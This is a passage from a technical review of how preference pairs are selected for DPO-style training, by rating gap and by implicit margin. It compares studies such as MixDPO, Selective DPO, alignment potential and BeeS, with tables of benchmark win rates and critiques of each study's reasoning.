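They recommend rejecting the worst of five responses and choosing the best of as many as the developer can generate. With this method, results improved for all four models as the number of samples grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama 3 8B Instruct dropped slightly after 100. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$. For normally distributed scores it is closer to $\mu-1.2\sigma$, but judging by the table, this seems to make little difference.

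### Fine-tuning on the close pairs instead

Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, split UltraFeedback into three groups by the gap between the two responses' original ratings. About half the pairs had a gap below 1. They drew 5,000 pairs from each group and trained Llama 3 8B on each sample with DPO. The model's win rate rose with the gap. On pairs with small gaps, the loss fell more slowly and the implicit rewards ranked fewer pairs correctly.

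Equal sample sizes rule out data volume as the cause, but the quality of the chosen responses can still differ between the groups. On a scale from 1 to 5, a pair with a gap of 3 must have a chosen response rated at least 4, while a pair with a gap of 0.5 could have one rated 2. An experiment with image generators has the same problem. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Self-Improvement of Diffusion Models via Group Preference Optimization*, generated four images per prompt and found that training on the pair with the widest score gap worked better than training on all six pairs, while training on the pair with the narrowest gap worked worst. In their illustration, the four images score 0.9, 0.1, 0.07 and 0.05, so the chosen image scores 0.9 in the widest pair and 0.07 in the narrowest.

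Pang and colleagues argue that close pairs are still useful with a different loss. Their method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from widest to narrowest gap and runs DPO on those with a gap of at least 0.5. It then runs supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the remaining 7,387 pairs. This avoids likelihood displacement because minimising the supervised loss directly raises the probability of the chosen response.

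The table compares MixDPO with SelectiveDPO and with DPO trained on all pairs. SelectiveDPO drops difficult pairs, but identifies them by validation loss instead of rating gap. Arena-Hard is a set of 500 demanding user prompts. GPT-4.1 judged the responses on all three benchmarks, so the win rates aren't comparable with those elsewhere.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
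|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 9.4% | 16.8% | 20.4% | 5.94 |
| Llama 3 8B, SelectiveDPO | 8.9% | 30.4% | 20.5% | 5.82 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixDPO | 14.4% | 36.7% | 16.6% | 6.17 |
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 5.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 5.14 |
| Mistral 7B, SelectiveDPO | 3.9% | 5.5% | 10.2% | 4.98 |
| Mistral 7B, MixDPO | 7.7% | 6.7% | 10.2% | 5.55 |

MixDPO did worse than DPO on Arena-Hard with Llama, although Pang and colleagues describe its improvement over DPO as consistent. They also tuned MixDPO's learning rate for each model, while most of the baselines were published models trained by other researchers.

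Another test with Llama compares MixDPO with dropping the close pairs. Three runs shared the same DPO stage on the sorted wide-gap pairs. One stopped there, one continued with DPO on the close pairs, and one continued with fine-tuning on the chosen responses from the close pairs. Fine-tuning gave a clearly higher length-controlled win rate than stopping, with little loss in the raw win rate. Some of this gain may come from shorter answers, since Pang and colleagues found that the fine-tuning stage counteracts DPO's tendency to make answers longer.

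The choice of pairs for each stage also matters. When they swapped the closest tenth of the pairs with the next-closest tenth, using the closest for DPO and the next-closest for fine-tuning, the length-controlled win rate fell from 14.4% to 8.7%, even though the amount of fine-tuning was about the same. They present this as a test of robustness to rating errors, but it is also some of their best evidence that DPO is the wrong loss for the closest pairs.

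MixDPO is sensitive to the threshold, though. Raising it from 0.5 to 1 sent about 18,700 pairs to fine-tuning and lowered the win rate to 6.5%, below plain DPO. At 1.5, the win rate was 3.8%, about the same as before any preference training. Fine-tuning on every chosen response in the dataset gave a win rate of 0.3%. So a short final stage of fine-tuning on the closest pairs seems to help, but UltraFeedback's chosen responses are poor examples for longer fine-tuning.

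### Does the chosen response do the work?

Pan and colleagues argue that wide-gap pairs work mainly because their chosen responses are better. In the formula given earlier, the ideal model is the reference model reweighted by $(\pi_w/\pi_l)^{1/\beta}$, where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses. Suppose the reference model produces good, middling and bad responses equally often, and 80% of the chosen responses are good, 19% middling and 1% bad. The table shows how the ideal model at $\beta=1$ depends on the rejected responses.

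| Rejected responses: good, middling, bad | Share of good responses from the ideal model |
|---|---|
| 10%, 20%, 70% | 89% |
| 10%, 70%, 20% | 96% |
| 70%, 20%, 10% | 52% |

The rejected responses differ greatly between the first two rows, but the ideal model is good in both. Bad responses are already rare among the chosen ones, so adding more of them to the rejected side changes little. Rejecting middling responses works slightly better because they are the main alternative to good ones. In the last row, most rejected responses are good, and the ideal model is much worse. At $\beta=0.1$, the share of good responses is still only 86% in the last row, compared with almost 100% in the others.

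The formula implies that making rejected responses worse brings little benefit once they are clearly different from the chosen ones. It doesn't make the chosen response more important in general, because the chosen and rejected distributions enter it as exact opposites, one in the numerator and one in the denominator.

Pan and colleagues also prove that DPO can't change the probability of a good response that never appears in the data. They assume each response's log-ratio can change independently. In a real network, responses share parameters, and Razin and colleagues' experiments with "Yes", "No" and "Never" showed probability moving to answers that weren't in the training pair.

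A stronger argument for the chosen response concerns training in which the rejected responses are fresh samples from the current model. Early in training every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average gradient of the DPO loss is approximately

$$-\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\mathbb{E}_{y_l\sim\pi_\theta}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\Big)$$

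The second average is the sum of $\pi_\theta\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta=\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta$ over all responses. This sum is the gradient of the total probability, which is always 1, so the average is zero. The remaining term is $\beta/2$ times the gradient for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses. A more accurate approximation adds a penalty for moving away from the reference model.

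Pan and colleagues tested this on a supervised fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, using the best available response to each UltraFeedback prompt as the chosen one. DPO with fresh rejected responses raised the length-controlled win rate from 12.7% to 37.6%. Ordinary DPO, with the worst response as the rejected one, reached 36.5%. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone reached 35.8%, so imitating the best responses gave nearly all of the gain. Pang and colleagues probably failed with the same kind of fine-tuning because their chosen responses were worse. They used the standard UltraFeedback pairs, while Pan and colleagues picked the best from several collections of responses.

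### Holding one side of the pair fixed

To separate the effects of the chosen and rejected responses, Pan and colleagues scored responses with a 27-billion-parameter Skywork reward model and sorted five per prompt into tiers from best to worst. They then fixed one response in each pair and varied the other. The table shows length-controlled win rates for UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a smaller dataset of 4,603 prompts, and average reward scores for UltraFeedback only. Each result is the average of three training runs.

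| Chosen and rejected tiers | Average scores, UltraFeedback | Win rate, UltraFeedback | Win rate, Open Assistant 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best and worst | −0.9 and −8.5 | 36.5% | 20.9% |
| Best and low | −0.9 and −4.9 | 34.5% | 19.2% |
| Best and medium | −0.9 and −4.2 | 34.2% | 19.3% |
| Best and high | −0.9 and −3.2 | 33.6% | 19.6% |
| High and worst | −3.2 and −8.5 | 30.9% | 17.4% |
| Medium and worst | −4.2 and −8.5 | 26.7% | 17.0% |
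| Low and worst | −4.9 and −8.5 | 25.8% | 15.2% |

On UltraFeedback, improving the rejected response from worst to high narrowed the reward gap by 5.3 points and reduced win rate by 2.9 points. Lowering the chosen response from best to low narrowed the gap by only 4.0 points but reduced win rate by 10.7 points. The change in the gap therefore doesn't explain the drop in win rate on its own.

The quality gap between the chosen and rejected responses has some effect. On UltraFeedback, scores on AlpacaEval 2, MMLU (a test of general knowledge) and IFEval (a test of precise instruction-following) all fall slightly with each improvement in the rejected response, although Pan and colleagues report no consistent trend.

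Training on poor chosen responses can also harm other abilities. It lowered the IFEval score from 74.3 to 66.5 when the chosen responses were low-tier ones from Open Assistant 2 and the rejected responses were the worst, even though the labels agreed with the reward model.

A further experiment used UltraFeedback datasets with wide or narrow gaps between the chosen and rejected responses, and with good or poor chosen responses. The rejected responses in two of the datasets were then swapped to change the gap while keeping the chosen responses identical.

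| Dataset | Average chosen score | Average gap | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide gap, good chosen | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen, narrower gap | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| Narrow gap, good chosen | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen, wider gap | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Wide gap, poor chosen | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Narrow gap, poor chosen | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

When the gaps were similar, better chosen responses added 8.7 points among the wide-gap datasets and 7.1 among the narrow-gap ones. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider gap added only 1.4 and 0.8 points. Pan and colleagues give a larger estimate of the gap's effect, 3.0 to 4.6 points, from datasets whose chosen responses they describe as equal in quality. The chosen responses' scores differ between those datasets by 0.6 and 1.4 points, so this estimate includes some of the effect of better chosen responses.

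### Reading the seven-point results again

Some of Xiao and colleagues' results fit this account well. When the chosen response is fixed at the highest-reward of 400, moving the rejected one from $\mu-2\sigma$ to $\mu$ lowers the win rate by less than a point, which leaves well over half of the gain. A rejected response near the mean also roughly resembles a fresh sample from the model, so training on these pairs should be similar to supervised fine-tuning on the best responses, at least early on.

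However, the quality of the chosen responses can't explain the poor result for the closest pairs, because the datasets that scored 48.18% and 34.63% have the same chosen responses. The 13.5-point difference must come from the rejected responses, and it is far larger than any difference Pan and colleagues found when they varied only the rejected response.

The next table compares different chosen responses at similar gaps for Llama 3 8B Instruct. It combines the 400-sample experiment with the results for the best and worst of two or five samples. Positions are in standard deviations from the mean, and those of the highest and lowest responses assume normally distributed scores.

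| Approximate gap | Chosen position | Rejected position | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +3.0 (highest of 400) | +2.0 | 28.4% |
| 1.0 | +2.0 | +1.0 | 35.2% |
| 1.1 | +0.6 (best of 2) | −0.6 (worst of 2) | 31.9% |
| 2.0 | +3.0 (highest of 400) | +1.0 | 42.3% |
| 2.0 | +2.0 | 0 | 46.8% |
| 2.3 | +1.2 (best of 5) | −1.2 (worst of 5) | 45.2% |
| 4.0 | +3.0 (highest of 400) | −1.0 | 48.3% |
| 4.0 | +2.0 | −2.0 | 50.7% |

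The win rate follows the gap much more closely than it follows the chosen score. Higher-scoring chosen responses don't reliably help at a given gap, and the highest-scoring response does worse than the one at $\mu+2\sigma$ in all three comparisons. This may be partly because scoring error substantially inflates the highest of 400 scores. The top scores may also be close together, which would make the gaps in those rows smaller than the table suggests.

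The results most likely conflict with those of Pan and colleagues because the two studies took their responses from different sources. Pan and colleagues used responses from many different models, and the best ones were often much better than anything the trained model would write, so the model could learn a lot by imitating them. Xiao and colleagues sampled every response from the model being trained. That model could already write the chosen response and needed to learn which of its own answers to produce more often, which depends on the contrast between the two responses.

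The rejected response in the closest pairs is also a good one. At $\mu+\sigma$ it scores higher than about 84% of the model's samples, and DPO trains the model away from it. The same thing happens in the last row of the good, middling and bad example, where most rejected responses are good. Small margins also make labels less reliable. If scoring error varies as much as true quality, as in the earlier example of best-against-worst pairing, about 24% of pairs one standard deviation apart have the wrong label, compared with almost none of the pairs four standard deviations apart.

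Pang and colleagues ran DPO on 2,000 pairs in which the chosen and rejected responses had identical ratings, using either high-rated or low-rated pairs. Llama 3 8B's length-controlled win rate fell from 3.7% to 2.7% with the high-rated pairs and 2.9% with the low-rated ones. Mistral 7B's rose from 2.4% to 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively. Having good responses on both sides was not enough for DPO, though the same responses might have been useful for supervised fine-tuning.

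### When a wider gap means fewer pairs

Raising the minimum gap usually also discards data. *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026), a study of Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), provides an extreme example. DNO is in practice a repeated form of DPO, though in theory it searches for a model that no other model beats on average, without assuming that every response has a single reward. In each of three rounds, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, GPT-4o contributes another, and GPT-4o rates them all from 0 to 6. A pair qualifies if the chosen response has a high rating and the gap between the two ratings is at least a set minimum.

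Tsai and colleagues varied this minimum while training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The table shows length-controlled win rates against GPT-4o, which was also the judge. The model scored 31.7% before training.

| Minimum gap | Pairs | Average chosen rating | Average rejected rating | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 148,764 | 5.78 | 3.70 | 36.6% |
| 2 | 55,402 | 5.81 | 3.39 | 37.7% |
| 3 | 24,926 | 5.79 | 2.01 | 39.0% |
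| 4 | 13,575 | 5.82 | 1.42 | 37.4% |
| 5 | 1,815 | 5.97 | 0.92 | 38.1% |

Raising the minimum gap from 1 to 5 removed nearly 99% of the pairs but changed the win rate by no more than 2.4 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so differences this small could be due to chance. At the study's batch size of 32, one pass through the 1,815 pairs with a gap of at least 5 takes 57 training steps, compared with about 4,650 for the 148,764 pairs with a gap of at least 1. The experiment therefore compares a small number of clear pairs with a large number of mixed ones, and the harm from having less data could have offset a benefit from wider gaps.

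Another of their experiments suggests that having less data did little harm. They varied the number of responses per prompt from one to seven, which changed the number of pairs from 6,733 to 68,819. The average ratings stayed at about 5.8 to 5.9 for chosen responses and 3.4 for rejected ones. The win rate stayed between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. This experiment used a different training setup, so its win rates aren't comparable with those in the table, and it didn't test sets as small as 1,815 pairs. But it suggests that tens of thousands of extra pairs of the same kind bring little benefit.

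If so, the margin experiment is close to Pan and colleagues' design with the chosen responses held fixed. The chosen ratings barely change between rows, the rejected responses get much worse, and the win rate stays about the same. Reducing the supply of good responses had a larger effect. When Tsai and colleagues removed GPT-4o's responses from the candidates, the length-controlled win rate fell from 43.9% to 37.0%. However, the raw win rate fell by less than a percentage point, and GPT-4o, which was also the judge, may favour models that have learned to write like it.

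The minimum gap also affects which prompts remain. A gap of 5 on a scale from 0 to 6 requires one response to fail almost completely, which is unlikely on prompts the model already handles well. The share of pairs whose chosen response came from GPT-4o also rose, from about 30% at the two lowest settings to between 35% and 38% at the others. Comparing equal numbers of pairs, as Pang and colleagues did, would control for the amount of data but not for these changes in content.

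Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, controlled for the number of pairs and one measure of the chosen response's quality. Their prompts contain several constraints, such as a word limit, and GPT-4o-mini checks whether each response meets them. If the chosen response breaks a constraint, the method reverses that constraint in the prompt, so "fewer than 200 words" becomes "at least 200 words". Every chosen response then meets all of its constraints, and the gap between the two responses is the number of constraints the rejected one breaks.

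Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was trained on 5,000 pairs at each of three gap sizes and tested on SysBench, which measures how well a model follows system prompts over several turns. The model met 80.9% of constraints after training on gaps of one, 82.9% after gaps of two and 83.2% after gaps of three or more. The widest gaps had a clearer lead on Multi-IF, another multi-turn test, where accuracy in the third turn was 61.3%, compared with 59.8% for gaps of two and 59.4% for gaps of one.

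Grading errors may partly explain the weak results from training on pairs with the smallest gaps, since a pair with a gap of one may be a tie if GPT-4o-mini misjudged one constraint.

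## Small implicit margins and the choice of informative pairs

Developers can also select pairs by implicit margin, which measures how strongly a language model already prefers the chosen response. One 2025 paper keeps the pairs with the smallest implicit margins because a model should have the most to learn from them, while another from the same year removes such pairs because they make the model worse. Both report better results than training on all the data.

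The two papers rank pairs in almost the same way. DPO's loss for a pair, $-\log\sigma(m)$, falls as the margin $m$ rises, so for any one model the pairs with the highest loss are those with the lowest margin. But the papers use different models to compute the margin, and they keep opposite ends of the ranking.

### Keeping the lowest tenth

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, compute margins with a version of Llama 3 8B already trained with several rounds of DPO, using its supervised fine-tuned predecessor as the reference model. They keep the 10% of pairs with the lowest margins and use them to train a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 with no earlier preference training. Its length-controlled win rate was 2.6% before this training, and the table gives the higher rates it reached afterwards.

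| Dataset | Lowest 10% of margins | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The lowest tenth beat a random tenth on all four datasets, but only by 0.9 to 1.3 points. A random tenth came within 1.5 points of the full dataset each time, and beat it on Skywork. Most of the saving in data therefore comes from this model needing few pairs, however the developer picks them.

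Qi and colleagues also trained reward models, using Gemma 2 2B, and tested them on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The selected tenth again beat a random tenth on every dataset, by 1.3 to 4.0 points, but the full dataset gave the best overall accuracy on all but SHP. They report that the selected tenth beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but their results show 11 out of 20. Selection hurt accuracy most on reasoning questions, where the RLHFlow scores were 69.9% with the selected pairs, 75.6% with random pairs and 77.2% with all pairs.

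The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the data with each of two existing models. On Skywork, selection and training together took 83 minutes, compared with 126 for training on the full dataset. Changing the selecting model made little difference to the reward models, whose overall accuracy on Skywork was 75.9% with Llama 3, 75.0% with Tulu 3 and 74.9% with Gemma 2.

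### Dropping the hardest half

In *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, Gao, Li and colleagues (2025) recorded the training step after which the implicit margin stayed above 0.4 for each of 300 held-out UltraFeedback pairs. The pairs reached this point in a similar order across 40 runs with four models and different samples of the training data, so some pairs seem to be harder than others for any model of this kind.

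Checking every pair after every step takes a lot of compute, so Selective DPO uses validation loss instead. It splits the dataset in half at random, trains a model with DPO on each half, and computes each model's loss on the half it hasn't seen. It does this for three different splits and averages each pair's three losses. These averages correlate with the learning order at about 0.93. Selective DPO then trains on the pairs with the lowest average loss, from easiest to hardest.

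In the main experiment, four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters trained on two datasets, with the pairs ordered from easy to hard. Their win rates rose at first and fell once training reached the hard pairs. On UltraFeedback, the fall averaged 9.4 points, as judged by ArmoRM. Training on only the easier pairs in random order worked about as well as training on them in sequence, so leaving out the hard pairs mattered more than the ordering. The experiment used the learning rate that worked best for ordinary DPO, which makes the comparison fairly strict.

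The table shows the results for UltraFeedback when Selective DPO keeps the easiest half.

| Model and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, DPO | 15.1% | 12.5% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B, SimPO | 21.5% | 20.8% | 16.6% |
| Mistral 7B, Selective DPO | 27.1% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 18.2% | 15.5% | 15.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, SimPO | 22.0% | 20.3% | 23.4% |
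| Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO | 24.9% | 25.3% | 24.1% |

Selective DPO's gains over DPO are much larger than any in Qi and colleagues' experiments, but they come partly from longer answers. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the method tends to lengthen answers. In Pang and colleagues' comparison, it raised Llama's raw win rate but not its length-controlled win rate.

Dropping hard pairs can also weaken some of a model's skills. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, Mistral scored 30.4% after DPO and 14.5% after Selective DPO. Mathematics is common among the hard pairs, and the model also began to give correct answers in a chatty form that the test's marking doesn't accept. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

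### Does a small margin mean a large gradient?

Qi and colleagues justify their rule with the weight $\sigma(-m)$ in DPO's gradient. Among pairs with a margin of zero or more, this weight is largest at zero, so they conclude that pairs with small margins give the strongest learning signal.

But the $m$ in the weight is the margin under the model being trained, whereas Qi and colleagues rank pairs by the margin under another model. The trained model's margin starts at zero on every pair, so all pairs begin with the same weight. At best, the selecting model's margin predicts which pairs will still have a small margin later in training. That prediction may well be possible, since Gao and colleagues found that different models learn pairs in a similar order.

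Negative margins are a bigger problem for the argument. The weight keeps rising as the margin falls below zero. Qi and colleagues set negative margins aside in the derivation as a sign of inverted preferences, but they rank pairs by signed margin, so the pairs with the most negative margins come first.

Pairs with negative margins could probably fill the whole selection. In Chittepu and colleagues' experiment, a DPO model's implicit rewards ordered 71% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs as labelled. If the selecting model does about as well, about 29% of its margins are negative, and the lowest tenth contains no pairs near zero. The selected pairs from Skywork were also longer than average, which fits this reading. A margin is a sum over tokens, so selecting margins near zero should tend to favour short responses. In practice, then, the rule is closer to keeping the pairs whose labels the selecting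 model contradicts most.

Wrong labels are more common among pairs where the selecting model contradicts the label. Suppose 10% of labels are wrong at random, and the model identifies the truly better response 80% of the time. It then contradicts 26% of the labels, and about 31% of those are wrong, roughly three times the rate in the whole dataset.

One of Qi and colleagues' results may show this effect. Their reward model scored 62.8% on RewardBench when trained on the lowest 5% of SHP, 70.6% with the lowest 10%, and 71.1% with the lowest 15%. Five per cent of SHP is about 19,000 pairs, more than twice as many as the selected tenth of Skywork, which produced a score of 75.9%. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to explain the low score, and a concentration of bad labels at the very bottom of the ranking is a better explanation. Training on a random 5% of SHP would help to distinguish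 between the two.

A large gradient isn't necessarily useful. A mislabelled pair with a margin of −2 has a weight of 0.88, so it pushes the model strongly in the wrong direction.

### Wrong labels or hard pairs?

Gao and colleagues tested whether the hard pairs harm training because their labels are wrong. They sorted one dataset by validation loss, reversed the labels of the hardest 40% and trained Mistral 7B on the result. The win rate still dropped when training reached these pairs, so they concluded that label noise is not the main cause.

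Reversing the labels on the hardest pairs could help only if more than half of those labels were wrong. If a quarter were wrong, reversing them all would leave three quarters wrong. The result therefore rules out a majority of wrong labels, but a smaller share could still be wrong and do harm.

Reversing only the labels that ArmoRM identified as wrong also did little, raising DPO's length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4% on Mistral and from 18.2% to 19.1% on Llama. This is better evidence for their view, although reward models such as ArmoRM are least reliable on close pairs.

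They argue instead that the hard pairs exceed the model's capacity. In support, they trained Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on about 7,000 pairs sorted from easy to hard, with ten runs for each size. They then fitted a curve to the win rates and found its peak.

| Model size | Share of the data at the peak |
|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | 64% |
| 7 billion | 71% |
| 14 billion | 81% |

Larger models could evidently use more of the data before performance began to fall. This may be because they have greater capacity or because they rank the pairs better. If 15% of the labels were wrong and a model ranked the pairs perfectly, all the mislabelled pairs would fall in the last 15%, and training on the first 85% would work best. A weaker model would scatter some of the mislabelled pairs among the good ones, so its performance would peak sooner. Because of the training order, a later peak also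 involves more training steps, which a larger model might tolerate better for other reasons.

Gao and colleagues' examples suggest that there are at least two kinds of hard pairs. The examples near the point where performance starts to fall are correctly labelled, but their tasks include adding a 15-digit number and translating Japanese into Filipino, which may well be too difficult for a 7-billion-parameter model. Gao and colleagues judge two of the three pairs with the highest loss to be mislabelled. In one of these, the chosen response to a simple multiple-choice question is an effusive paragraph about World Cup tickets, and the rejected response is "Yes."

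The three easiest pairs help explain the World Cup example. In all of them, the rejected response is full of giggling and bouncing, so the model has apparently learned that this style is rejected. When a response in a similar style is labelled as preferred, the margin becomes strongly negative. A high validation loss can therefore mean that a pair contradicts the rest of the dataset, even when its content is easy.

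### Training on each part of the ranking

Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, trained separate models on pairs with very positive, near-zero and very negative implicit margins. To compute the margins for each dataset, they trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on 2,000 random pairs from that dataset. They then trained a fresh copy of the 3B model for each group, using 2,000 pairs from that group. The table gives win rates judged by GPT-4. The opponent differs between datasets, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

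| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | Anthropic dialogues | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5% | 84.3% | 82.9% |
| Most positive margins | 30.8% | 92.3% | 89.8% |
| Margins near zero | 43.0% | 81.3% | 77.1% |
| Most negative margins | 19.8% | 32.0% | 37.0% |
| All pairs | 36.8% | 92.0% | 81.0% |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs on all three datasets, though only on UltraFeedback was the difference clearly larger than the sampling error. Pairs with very negative margins did by far the worst on every dataset. Pairs with very positive margins were usually the best choice, but on the Reddit summaries they did much worse than random pairs.

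The training loss fell as quickly on the most negative pairs as on the most positive ones, and levelled off at a higher value on the pairs near zero. So the model learns the most negative pairs easily, but training on them makes it worse. This counts against limited capacity as the explanation for the hardest pairs in Gao and colleagues' ranking, though it could still apply to the pairs near zero.

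These results also make Qi and colleagues' success puzzling, if their rule does select mostly negative margins. The most likely reason is that their selecting model learned its preferences from a different dataset. Deng and colleagues' selector, like Gao and colleagues', learned from the same dataset that it ranked, so a strongly negative margin marks a pair that goes against that dataset's general pattern. When Qi and colleagues' selector gives an SHP pair a negative margin, the cause may be that Reddit voters' preferences differ from those in the selector's training data, and the label may still be a good example of what SHP is meant to teach.

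Qi's and Gao's results also conflict less than their explanations do. On UltraFeedback, Qi and colleagues' lowest tenth matched the full dataset on length-controlled win rate, and Gao and colleagues' easiest half beat it. Both results can be true because neither team trained one model on both ends of the same ranking. Qi and colleagues include a baseline that they attribute to Gao and colleagues, but they describe it as choosing pairs with large policy margins and low reward-model uncertainty, and they limit it to 10% of the data. Selective DPO keeps half, and Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few easy pairs also hurts performance.

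The two teams also trained different starting models. Gao and colleagues used a reward model as the judge in their main experiment, while Qi and colleagues used GPT-4o. Either difference could account for a few points.

An experiment to settle this would use one dataset and compute every pair's margin with both kinds of selector, one trained on the other half of the data and one aligned elsewhere. The pairs would be sorted into bands from strongly negative to strongly positive, with equal numbers drawn from each band and the bands matched for length, explicit margin and the quality of the chosen responses. Models of several sizes would then be trained on each band, once with the original labels and once after careful raters had checked them. If checking the labels removed the harm from the negative bands, label noise was the cause. If the corrected pairs still hurt small models and helped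 large ones, Gao and colleagues would be right about capacity. If Qi and colleagues are right, training on correctly labelled pairs near zero should produce better models than training on strongly positive ones.

### Alignment potential

At DPO's ideal optimum, a pair's implicit margin equals its true reward difference. The distance between the explicit and implicit margins should therefore show how much a model can still learn from the pair. Huang and colleagues build their selection rule, alignment potential, on this idea:

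$$M_{AP}=\big|r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big|-\big|\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)-\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big|$$

A pair scores highly if the reward model sees a large difference between the responses and the language model sees almost none.

Using absolute values guards against wrong labels. In the earlier example with an explicit margin of 6.2 and an implicit margin of −5.5, the prompt asks what Zulu soldiers are called and requires "No answer" if the passage doesn't contain the name. The passage doesn't contain it, but the reward model gave a wrong answer the higher score. Subtracting the signed margins gives $6.2-(-5.5)=11.7$, nearly seven times the dataset's average for this difference, so the mislabelled pair would be among the first to enter the training set. With absolute values, the score is $6.2-5.5=0.7$, below its average of about 1.3.

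The drawback is that a pair with the same margins and a correct label also scores 0.7, although the language model badly needs correcting on it. To check whether the trade-off is worthwhile, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge samples from the top-scoring tenth of pairs under each version. GPT-4 agreed with the labels more often when the scores used absolute values.

However, their theorem doesn't support this choice. It shows that always training on the pair with the largest gap converges in less than half the steps that random sampling needs, but it defines the gap as the absolute difference between the signed margins, which is 11.7 for the Zulu pair. The proof can use this definition because it assumes that the true rewards are known.

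In the main comparison, each selection rule picked 40% of a dataset, about 24,000 pairs, and Llama 3 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 9B were trained on them with SimPO. Selecting by alignment potential beat random selection on length-controlled win rate by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1 points. It also beat selecting by large explicit margins alone or small implicit margins alone, both in this comparison and when PairRM was the labeller or DPO was the loss.

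The advantage was smaller when the models wrote their own new training data. The model rewrote 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts, and the selection rules determined which 10,000 new pairs to add. With DPO, Llama reached 42.8% with alignment potential and 40.0% with explicit margins, but adding pairs from another 10,000 ordinary UltraFeedback prompts gave 42.7%. For Gemma, the two selection rules gave results within 0.6 points of each other with either loss.

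The two margins are on different scales, so Huang and colleagues divide each by its standard deviation and multiply the implicit one by a tuned weight, which was 1, 2.5 or 5 in most experiments. The tunable weight gives their score some advantage over rules without one, and weights this high make the score depend heavily on the implicit margin.

Selecting pairs only for their small implicit margins also beat random selection in these experiments, but it did worse than random in those of Deng and colleagues. The results probably differ because the margins were measured at different stages of training. Huang and colleagues used SimPO's implicit reward under the starting model, before any training on the pairs, so a small margin means that the model has no preference yet. Deng and colleagues' selector had already trained on similar pairs and still had no preference when the margin was small,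 which suggests that the pair is ambiguous or very hard. Huang and colleagues also paired the best and worst of five responses, so fewer of their pairs would have been ties.

### Combining two sources

Deng and colleagues found that implicit margins from 1B and 3B models agreed closely, but those from their 3B model had almost no relation to the margins from a Skywork reward model. Their method, BeeS, therefore combines an external reward model with a small DPO-trained model and keeps the pairs that both models clearly rank in the labelled order.

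BeeS first converts each source's margin $m_i$ into a rough probability that the label is right. It cuts off margins below $L=-2$ and above an upper limit $U$, and rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1:

$$p_i=\frac{\mathrm{clip}(m_i,L,U)-L}{U-L},\qquad P=\frac{p_1p_2}{p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}$$

The second formula is Bayes' rule for two independent sources. With $U=8$, a margin of 0 becomes a probability of 0.2 rather than 0.5, so a tie counts as evidence against the label. A pair with margins of 7 and 0 gets probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, which combine to 0.69, the same score as a pair with margins of 4 and 4. If one source gives a margin of −2 or lower, the combined score is zero even if the other source strongly favours the label. These probabilities are not calibrated, but the rule uses them only to rank pairs.

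With 2,000 pairs, BeeS scored 83.3% on the Reddit summaries, 90.3% on the Anthropic dialogues and 91.7% on UltraFeedback, so it did not fail on the summaries as selection by positive implicit margins did. The next table shows length-controlled win rates for Llama 3 8B with 6,000 pairs. "Own responses" means a version of UltraFeedback with responses from the instruction-tuned model.

| Selection | Base model, UltraFeedback | Instruct model, UltraFeedback | Base model, own responses | Instruct model, own responses |
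|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 12.3% | 22.7% | 11.6% | 31.5% |
| Large external margin | 16.6% | 26.3% | 21.1% | 35.1% |
| Large implicit margin | 19.3% | 29.7% | 18.9% | 33.7% |
| BeeS | 19.5% | 30.0% | 21.7% | 36.4% |
| All pairs | 17.3% | 28.6% | 19.9% | 32.3% |

BeeS is only 0.2 to 1.3 points ahead of the better single margin, but combining the margins is a sensible default because the better one depends on the dataset and a developer wouldn't know in advance which it is. BeeS's lead over training on all pairs was about 8 points for Mistral 7B and 6.5 for Qwen2.5 7B, but only 0.2 for Qwen2.5 14B. This is roughly what we would expect from Gao and colleagues' finding that larger models can use more of the data.

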